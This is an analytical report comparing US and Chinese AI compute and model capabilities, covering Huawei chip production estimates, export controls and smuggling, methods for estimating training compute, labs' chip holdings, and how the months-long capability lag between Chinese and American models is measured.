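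Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the US restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. That takes 6.1 million stacks, or 7.6 million if a fifth of the chips failed in packaging. At the same failure rate, the 2.8 million stacks left over are enough for 280,000 working 910Cs. Epoch adds another 150,000 because Huawei used some smuggled HBM in 2025 instead of its stockpile.

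The smuggling figures are the weakest part of this estimate. Epoch inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative.

If Epoch is right, earlier forecasts of Huawei's output were too low. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* treated 800,000 chips in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate. Epoch's central estimate for 2025 is now 800,000 chips. In January 2026, CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* put all Chinese production for the year at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s, or 390,000 H100e, which is less than half of Epoch's figure for Huawei alone.

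CNAS relied partly on a SemiAnalysis forecast that assumed HBM supply would limit chip production, but half of Huawei's chips in 2026 don't use HBM. An estimate based on the scarcest input is an upper limit only until a company designs chips that don't need that input. Avoiding HBM made the 950PR slower. It has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C and is mainly suited to the first stage of inference, when the chip processes the user's prompt.

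The larger conclusion still holds, though. Even with aggressive assumptions that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, CFR found that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027.

### Projections to 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026. Its projection to 2028 assumes that Huawei then uses only Chinese HBM, mostly from the memory maker CXMT. CXMT's HBM production rises from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei's share of this falls from 75 to 65 percent as other Chinese chip designers compete for it.

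On these assumptions Huawei makes about 1 million H100e in 2028, around 1 percent of Nvidia's output, which by then is nearly 100 million. Epoch splits the gap into two factors:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Combined gap | about 200 times | about 100 times |

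China's memory supply catches up quickly, but Nvidia gets more and more computing out of each gigabyte. US controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Huawei plans to compensate by using larger packages and connecting thousands of chips into one system. The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, where Huawei's 2028 output would be 3.2 percent of Nvidia's.

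The 200 in the table and the 25-to-1 ratio are both for 2026, but the 200 includes only chips with Chinese HBM, about 120,000 H100e, while the 25-to-1 ratio includes everything Huawei makes. The 2028 projection is better read as a low case than as a forecast, because it excludes the kinds of memory used in more than four fifths of Huawei's 2026 output. Epoch notes that Huawei's published plans show no further use of slower memory through 2029, but those plans could change if HBM stays scarce.

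Epoch made a rough calculation for 2030, optimistically assuming that Chinese memory production would grow eighteenfold from the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, or 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. The calculation also relies on guessed specifications for a chip that Huawei hasn't described.

Several things could make these projections wrong. Smuggling could raise Huawei's output, but even if smugglers brought in ten times as much HBM as Chinese supply in 2028, worth over $40 billion, Huawei would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. New AI methods that need less memory bandwidth would make slower memory more useful, though they would help Nvidia's customers too. Huawei could also pair more processing power with each gigabyte of memory, but SMIC's capacity might then become the limit. If packaging or processor dies run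 short first, Huawei will make less than Epoch projects. Nvidia also has a memory shortage, and reports of how much memory its 2028 chip will have range from 192 gigabytes to one terabyte.

Huawei's most ambitious idea, stacking processor dies vertically, won't reach its AI chips until 2030, so it matters more for the 2030s than for this decade.

### From two companies to two countries

Nvidia's and Huawei's output only approximate US and Chinese supply. IFP assumes that US buyers get three quarters of the American chips that don't go to China, which would be about 17 million of Nvidia's 23 million H100e, but the 23 million excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80 percent of Chinese-made AI compute, so the other Chinese makers would add about 220,000 H100e.

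Smuggling changes the comparison more than either correction. In October 2025, when the US was considering sales of the B30A, a half-size version of Nvidia's best Blackwell chip, IFP estimated how much compute each country would add in 2026, measured in equivalents of the full chip, the B300. American companies would produce 6.89 million and China 167,000. US buyers would get 5.17 million of the American total, giving the US an advantage of 31 to 1. But if smugglers diverted 4 percent of American production, China would gain 276,000, more than its own factories could make, and the US advantage would fall to between 11 and 12 to 1.

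Legal B30A sales to China would have reduced the US advantage in added compute to 4 to 1 or less, and in the most extreme scenario China would have added slightly more compute than the US. The Trump administration decided against selling the B30A.

IFP counts one B300 as equivalent to five Huawei 910Cs, or about 3.9 H100e, so it estimates Chinese production at about 640,000 H100e. Epoch's figures for Huawei and the other makers give 1.1 million, which would reduce the US advantage from 31 to 1 to about 18 to 1, before counting any smuggled chips.

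The estimated gap also depends on arithmetic precision. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts the US advantage without exports or smuggling at 21 to 1 with eight-bit numbers and 49 to 1 with four-bit numbers, which Nvidia's B300 processes three times as fast as eight-bit ones. The higher figure assumes that Huawei's chips gain no speed from four-bit numbers. That was true of the 910C, but the Ascend 950 processes them twice as fast as eight-bit numbers.

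### The H200 rule and what reached China

The H200 was the next candidate for export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule caps exports at half of US shipments, measured by total processing performance. The count runs from the chip's first commercial shipment in the US to the date of the license application. Since every H200 has the same performance, the cap effectively limits the number of H200s that can be exported.

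The cap therefore limits cumulative sales of each chip, but not China's total compute or how much it can add in a year. An older chip that has already sold well in the US gets a large allowance at once, and that allowance barely grows after American buyers move to newer chips. CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s, 85 percent of them (1.7 million) to US customers, so China could buy half that number, or 850,000. A similar AMD chip brings the total to 890,000 H100e. If the government also licensed the H100 and other eligible chips, China could get 2.3 million.

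At the time, legal purchases looked likely to be China's main source of new compute. If China had imported 890,000 H100e, imports would have made up 70 percent of the total of imports and domestic production using CNAS's low estimate of Chinese production, and about half using Epoch's estimate for Huawei. The Institute for Progress calculated that unlimited H200 sales would cut the US advantage in new compute to between 6.7 to 1 and 1.2 to 1. It also argued that making H200s for China would use memory and factory capacity that would otherwise go into chips for American buyers.

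Both governments then restricted sales further. In March the US considered limiting each Chinese buyer to 75,000 chips (Bloomberg, *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer*, 2026). By August, when the first H200s arrived, each company was apparently allowed up to 100,000, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). The Chinese government wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference and was expected to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total (CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Several large internet companies got about 10,000 each.

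In November Nvidia stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia gave no reason for the halt and didn't say whether it was permanent.

Two people cited by CNA say about 600,000 more H200s are in Hong Kong, waiting for the Chinese government to let them in. This number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. An eight-chip H200 server cost around $300,000 in late 2025, before the price tripled on China's unofficial market. At the earlier price of $37,500 per chip, the $2.4 billion in sales would cover about 64,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $22.5 billion. Nvidia may still own most of the chips in Hong Kong, it may have sold them in other quarters or to intermediaries,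 or the 600,000 figure may be wrong.

A bigger unknown is how much compute China will gain from the RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that Nvidia can export under the existing limits. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of them, worth over $35 billion at list prices. If each card has even a tenth of an H100's computing power, they would add more than 300,000 H100e once delivered.

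### Growth, share and gap

Two people can describe the same year very differently. For example, suppose China starts with 1.8 million H100e, the estimate of its installed stock at the end of 2025, out of 20 million worldwide. The only chips added are one year of output from Huawei and Nvidia, with all of Huawei's chips staying in China and none of Nvidia's going there.

| | Start | One year later |
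|---|---|---|
| China's stock | 1.8m | 2.7m |
| World stock | 20m | 43.9m |
| China's share | 9.0% | 6.1% |
| Rest of the world minus China | 16.4m | 38.5m |

China's stock grows by about half, its share falls by a third, and the absolute gap more than doubles. Growth is the best guide to what Chinese developers can do that they couldn't a year earlier. Share is a better guide to how they will fare against competitors whose compute is growing faster. The absolute gap measures how much more work those competitors can do.

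A fuller estimate for 2026 is less favorable to the US. Huawei and the other Chinese makers supply 1.1 million H100e, and legal H200s add perhaps 60,000 to 200,000. Smuggling might add 312,000 if it matches ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025, or 920,000 if it takes 4 percent of Nvidia's output. China would then add between 1.5 and 2.2 million H100e in total, and the US would add about 8 to 12 times as much from Nvidia alone.

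China's share of the world's compute would end the year between about 7 and 9 percent, so it might hardly fall. New chips from Google and Amazon would lower the share, while the graphics cards and the H200s in Hong Kong would raise it. The H200s alone could add more than a percentage point.

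## Estimating the compute used to train frontier models

China may end 2026 with 7 to 9 percent of the world's AI compute, but no developer will train a model on all of it. A model's training compute depends on how many chips its developer uses and for how long. Most American developers don't disclose their models' training compute, so analysts estimate it either from the size of the model and its training data or from the chips the developer used.

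### Two ways to estimate a training run

The first method counts the arithmetic. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process a token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more. This gives a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

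"Active" matters because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, is a good example because DeepSeek published the inputs to both methods. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 37 billion by 14.8 trillion gives 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give an estimate 18 times too high.

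The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is typically 30 to 50 percent in large runs, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind its database of models. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, each of which can do 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At full speed, the chips would have done 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in that time. The two methods agree if utilization was 33 percent.

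That utilization figure is plausible, but it comes from dividing one estimate by the other, so the hardware data doesn't independently confirm the compute estimate. DeepSeek trained the model partly with 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is about twice as high. Measured against that peak, utilization was about 17 percent. An analyst who had only the chip-hours and assumed typical utilization of the 8-bit peak would have overestimated the run's compute by a factor of two to three. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because hardware estimates usually require a guess about utilization.

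Neither formula measures the extra engineering work caused by the export controls. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the H800's links to other chips in the same server run at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100. DeepSeek avoided a common way of splitting calculations between chips because it would have overloaded those links. A developer with H100s could have done the same 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations with less engineering work.

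### A 2026 model and an American comparison

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives parameters and tokens for two newer open-weight models, so the first formula works for them too.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
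| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

Training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about three times as much compute as training V3. If DeepSeek used its chips as efficiently as it did for V3, the run would have needed about 8.2 million H800-hours, or 5,700 H800s running for two months. That is 0.3 percent of China's installed stock at the end of 2025.

The true figure must be higher, because the formula counts each token once and stops at the end of pre-training (when a model learns to predict text). Unlike V3's training, V4's was unstable, and DeepSeek sometimes had to return to an earlier version of the model and repeat work. After pre-training, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, and trained the final model to imitate them. The formula also omits some of the computation that relates tokens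 to one another, which grows with the length of the text.

OpenAI doesn't publish the figures needed for the same calculation, but its spending allows a rough estimate. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of released models, such as GPT-4.5. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed in its cost estimate for V3, that would buy 250 million chip-hours. If the chips were H100s running at V3's utilization, they would have performed about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or 30 times the training compute of V4-Pro. Varying the price from $1.50 to $3 and utilization from 30 to 50 percent gives a range of roughly 18 to 60 times.

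The $500 million paid for several models, so the gap between the largest single training runs is smaller than this. On the other hand, the comparison is between a Chinese model from 2026 and American spending from 2024, and OpenAI's total compute more than quadrupled in 2025.

A ratio of training compute is also a poor measure of how much better one model is than another. V4-Flash used about a quarter less compute than the original DeepSeek-V3, but better data and methods made up for this, and its pre-trained version beat that of DeepSeek-V3.2 on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests.

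### How uncertain the estimates are

Epoch AI labels each estimate in its database as confident, likely or speculative. It expects the true value to fall, 90% of the time, within a factor of 3 of a confident estimate, 10 of a likely one and 31 of a speculative one. The GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about the chips and how long they ran. If either of two estimates is speculative, the models could have used the same amount of compute even if one appears to have used 30 times as much as the other.

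When even secondhand reports are missing, Epoch AI can infer a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating compute to scores for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute would normally produce the unknown model's scores. This can badly distort a US–China comparison. A Chinese model that got its abilities by distilling an American one would score higher than its own training compute would suggest, so the method would overestimate that compute. Epoch warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark performance, since they already assume a relationship between the two.

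### National shares of training compute

Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses the estimates in Epoch's database to calculate national shares of training compute. For each year, it adds up the training compute of models published in the US, in China and everywhere else. If a model's developers come from several countries, each country gets an equal share of its compute. Models without a compute estimate are left out. On this measure, the US and China account for nearly all training compute as of August 2026.

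The missing estimates can greatly distort the split between the US and China. Suppose the only models in a given year were the two DeepSeek-V4 models and two American models, one trained with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the other with a tenth as much. China's share of the training compute would be 4 percent. If nobody could estimate the larger American model's compute, China's share would appear to be 29 percent.

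Something similar is probably happening in the real data. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on the training compute of closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. DeepSeek still publishes the two numbers the formula needs. China's measured share could therefore rise just because American companies have become more secretive.

Splitting a model's compute equally between countries also causes errors. If two researchers at a Chinese university helped with a model that an American company trained on its own chips, half the compute would count as Chinese.

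Adding up the training compute of individual models can also count the same training more than once. Epoch AI includes the compute of the underlying pre-trained model in each model's total. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. A simple sum would count GPT-4o's pre-training again for each of these models, and Poleg doesn't describe any correction for this.

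Finally, the database covers only a selection of models. Epoch AI aims to include those that were the best of their kind when released, have more than 1,000 citations or a million monthly users, or are of similar historical importance. If a country trained hundreds of modest models for its factories and hospitals, few of them would appear in the database.

### Experiments and failed runs

Even a perfect estimate of a final training run would leave out most of the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million but said this excluded earlier research and experiments. Developers also use compute to generate training data and to train models they never release.

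Denain and Wu estimated how much this adds for three companies. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, had to disclose their research and development (R&D) spending on compute when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the training compute of the models each of the two had released, converted it to dollars, and divided it by the disclosed spending. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch estimate.

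| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The last column multiplies the two before it. MiniMax's high share depends heavily on a guess about the training cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have been from $5 million to $51 million. If DeepSeek's share was between OpenAI's and MiniMax's, V3's $5.6 million training run would imply $25 million to $58 million of R&D compute.

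OpenAI spent 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs but 35 times as much on R&D compute overall. For Z.ai, the ratios are 18 and 23. Comparing final runs alone therefore understates how much more OpenAI could experiment. A follower may not need to experiment as much, since it can often see which ideas worked for the leader. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

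These are shares of spending. Chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

### From pre-training to post-training

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after pre-training, mainly reinforcement learning. It accounted for 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3, or 0.2 percent. As late as June 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pre-training.

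Qian, a researcher at the AI policy organization GovAI, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of how the combined compute of two US companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, is divided. Post-training's share rises from about 5 percent in early 2024 to a projected 55 percent in late 2026, while pre-training's share falls from 67 percent to a projected 7 percent.

SemiAnalysis's 67 percent probably includes pre-training experiments as well as final runs, which would explain why it is so much higher than the tenth of OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute that Denain and Wu attribute to final runs alone. If so, the estimates are consistent. Pre-training and post-training add up to 72 percent of the two companies' compute in early 2024, and OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute was about 74 percent of the $6.8 billion it reportedly spent on cloud computing that year.

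Pre-training compute can grow even as its share of the total falls. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and would be up almost 70-fold if it quadrupled again in 2026. If SemiAnalysis' percentages applied to OpenAI alone, its pre-training compute would have grown about sevenfold over the three years, and its post-training compute about 750-fold.

As a result, the formula based on parameters and tokens is much less useful. It gives the same compute estimate for every model OpenAI built on GPT-4o, although SemiAnalysis attributes 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's models to post-training. If SemiAnalysis' projection is right, pre-training will make up about 11 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined training and research compute in late 2026, down from 93 percent in early 2024.

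The formula could in principle be extended to reinforcement learning, where the model needs about 2 operations per active parameter to write each token of an attempt and 6 more to learn from it. But an outsider would need to know how many tokens the model wrote and how many of its attempts the developer discarded. Chip-hours don't help much either, because utilization is low and hard to guess. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 percent utilization for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix.

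It isn't clear which country this omission favors. If American labs have moved into post-training faster than Chinese ones, comparisons of pre-training runs understate the American lead. But DeepSeek's many specialist models suggest that Chinese developers are also moving into post-training.

### How much compute each lab has

Given these problems, a lab's total compute may be more informative than the compute it used to train one model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates this total for five American labs, counting chips used for research, training and inference, whether the lab owns or rents them.

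| Lab | H100e, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of world's working AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

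The last column divides each median by 16 million H100e, Epoch AI's estimate of how much of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 was running, assuming that installation takes about three months. Together the five labs used about 38 percent of that running compute. If installation takes six months, only 12 million H100e were running and the labs' share was about half. The rest went to cloud customers, smaller developers, the systems that choose advertisements and videos, and other uses.

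The estimate for OpenAI is the most solid because the company disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this power to a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI used the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A newer Blackwell chip needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.5 H100e. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million from the power figure.

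The other estimates are less certain. The figure for Anthropic starts from a leaked memo in which OpenAI, its main competitor, estimated Anthropic's power capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. For DeepMind and Meta, it is hard to work out how much of the parent company's compute goes to the AI lab. About half of Google's AI compute, for example, goes to its cloud business.

OpenAI alone used almost as much compute as China's installed stock of 1.8 million H100e. To match OpenAI, a Chinese lab would have needed 62 percent of all the compute accessible to Chinese companies. According to ChinaTalk, such concentration is unlikely because Chinese developers compete vigorously with one another for chips. The gap between the leading labs could therefore be larger than the national ratio of about 5 to 1, if China's compute is spread across more labs.

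The Chip Users explorer covers no Chinese labs, so the best direct comparison is again R&D spending. At $2 per chip-hour, MiniMax's $141 million would pay for about 8,000 H800s running all year, and Z.ai's $216 million for about 12,300. The true figure for Z.ai is somewhat higher because its disclosure doesn't cover the hardware it owns. OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024 would pay for about 285,000 chips at the same rate. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about half of its compute for R&D, or roughly 870,000 H100e. That is nearly seven times the 128,000 that ChinaTalk estimated for all training in China.

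MiniMax and Z.ai are small companies, though, and the comparison would look different for ByteDance or Alibaba. Tencent's Japanese contract alone covers about 37,500 H100e, three to five times the R&D fleet of either MiniMax or Z.ai.

Labs' shares of compute can also change much faster than countries' shares. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI. By the estimates above, the deal would increase Anthropic's compute by a quarter and cut xAI's by almost half, without changing the US total.

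## Measuring how many months Chinese models trail

Compute is only an input, so analysts also compare the finished models. They usually express the result as a time lag, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a set of tasks and test models from both countries on them.
2. Put the results on a single scale, so that each model has one score.
3. For each country, draw a line showing the best score that any of its models had reached by each date. The line looks like a staircase because it stays flat until a better model comes out.
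4. Start from the Chinese line and measure horizontally, back to the date when the American line was at the same height.

The horizontal distance is the time lag, and the vertical distance on a given date is the score gap. Published estimates of the lag for 2026 range from about two to nine months, and much of the variation comes from analysts' choices in these steps.

### Putting every model on one scale

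A simple average of test results works badly, because models often take different tests and because solving a hard task is better evidence of ability than solving an easy one. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists use to grade exams, deals with both problems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, uses a version of it. CAISI (2026) treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions, and assumes that

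probability of success = σ(ability − difficulty)

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>), a function that turns any number into a probability. If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50 percent chance of solving it. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73 percent, and if it is one unit lower, 27 percent.

Researchers estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, since neither can be observed directly, by finding the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. Tasks that only strong models solve get high difficulty scores, and models that solve those tasks get high ability scores. The scores of two models that took different tests can still be compared if enough other models took both tests.

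Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary. CAISI scales its points so that a 200-point advantage triples a model's odds of success, meaning its chance of succeeding divided by its chance of failing.

The formula gives each model a single ability. This is a simplification, because a model can be excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking.

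### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the month of its release, and published the results on May 1. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Benchmark | Subject | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 20% | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 20% | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
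| PortBench | Software | 10% | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 10% | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 10% | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 10% | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 6.7% | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

CAISI weighted the five subjects equally and split each subject's weight equally among its benchmarks. Applying this rule to these nine benchmarks gives the weights in the table. CAISI's full trend calculation covered 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

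CAISI ran V4 on rented H200 and B200 chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends, including the longest thinking mode. It checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond. In the software and cybersecurity tests, where a model works through many steps using software tools, CAISI ran every model inside the same agent program. It also limited each model to 1 million weighted tokens on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified, with some kinds of token counting more than others. CAISI thinks these limits may partly explain why its SWE-Bench scores are usually lower than other testers'.

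Two of the benchmarks were held out, meaning their tasks were not public and developers should not have been able to train on them. One is PortBench, which CAISI built to test whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. The other is the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, although a few outside parties may have seen its tasks.

The overall scores were 1260 for GPT-5.5, 999 for Opus 4.6, 800 for V4 and 749 for GPT-5.4 mini. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 should multiply the odds by 3<sup>2.3</sup>, or about 12.5. GPT-5.5 should solve a task 93 percent of the time if V4 solves it half the time, and 58 percent of the time if V4 solves it 10 percent of the time. Both models' scores have a 95 percent margin of error of 28 points, so if the errors are independent, the true ratio of the odds is probably between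 10 and 16.

No row of the table shows such a large difference, except the mathematics test on which GPT-5.5 got everything right. On PortBench the odds ratio is only about 4.5. These smaller ratios are consistent with the larger difference because averaging easy and hard tasks hides part of the gap. Suppose V4 has a 90 percent chance on half of a benchmark's tasks and a 10 percent chance on the other half, for an average of 50 percent. With that difference, GPT-5.5 would have chances of 99 and 58 percent, for an average of 79 percent, and the odds ratio calculated from the averages would be only 3.7.

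CAISI concluded that V4 performs about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier, and put the lag at about eight months. But V4 was cheap for its ability, costing less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

### Two months or eight

On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, however, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

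CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. A developer can choose tests that suit its model or train the model specifically for them. According to the Interconnects newsletter article *GLM-5.3*, AI companies commonly buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind.

The two software benchmarks seem to show this. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 percentage points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 34 on the non-public PortBench. However, GPT-5.4 mini scored almost the same as V4 on both. PortBench may just be better at separating strong models from middling ones, in which case we can infer little from V4's low score about how DeepSeek trained it.

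CAISI's choices also affect the result. V4 did worst in cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, which have only one benchmark each, so those two benchmarks carry a lot of weight. V4 trails GPT-5.5 by an average of 20 percentage points if the subjects count equally, but by 14 if the nine benchmarks do. CAISI also tested V4 on only some of the hacking challenges and used its statistical model to estimate the rest.

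The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls. But CAISI's finding about V4 is consistent with an independent index from Epoch AI, which scored V4 at 149.2 and GPT-5 at 150 in September.

CAISI's next assessment showed a shorter lag. It found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both released within the previous two months.

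### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) also puts models on one scale, but it uses each model's overall score on a benchmark rather than its results on individual tasks. Its equation gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, plus a slope for how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The two models came out less than 14 months apart, so 20 points is a little over a year of American progress.

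To measure the US–China lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model so far and finds the last date when the best American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. By this measure, the lag from 2023 to December 2025 averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The 14-month maximum is the time from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed it.

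Epoch's scores from September 1, 2026 extend the series. The best Chinese model was then Kimi K3 (157.3), which the Beijing startup Moonshot AI had released on July 16. The most recent American leader it matched was GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2), released on February 5. The lag fell from 7.9 months the day before Kimi K3's release to 5.3 months on the day it came out, then grew to 6.8 months by September 1.

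The lag grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model appears, then drops suddenly. A lag quoted on the day of a Chinese release is therefore shorter than the average. Over the first eight months of 2026, the lag ranged from 5.3 to 9.6 months and averaged 7.3, almost the same as the 2023–2025 average.

These calculations count the months from the release of the matching American model, as Epoch's 14-month figure for GPT-4 does. An analyst could also count from the date a better American model took the lead. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and stayed at or within a fraction of a point of the top until Gemini 3 Pro came out in November. A Chinese model that matched GPT-5 the next April was eight months behind counting from August, or five counting from November. For 2026 as a whole, using the later starting date would reduce the average lag from 7.3 months to 6.0.

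CAISI's eight months is also the lag of one model, V4, so it isn't quite a national lag. V4 wasn't the best Chinese model on Epoch's scale when it came out. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored 151.0, and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 150.9. If a tester hasn't tested a country's best models, its line for that country's best score so far will be too low.

In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Epoch put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Z.ai had launched GLM-5.3 in August, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Epoch's estimate fits the 6.8 months calculated above for September 1 and ChinaTalk's December estimate of six to seven months.

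### Converting points to months

Some sources give only a score gap, which can be converted to months by dividing it by the rate of progress, but the result depends on which period's rate is used. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Before that, it rose by 6 points a year. A gap of 8 points therefore equals about seven months at the recent rate but 16 months at the earlier one.

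Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed model by the same amount, an average of 8 points, from January 1 to May 28, 2026. Yet it reports an average time lag of four months, not seven.

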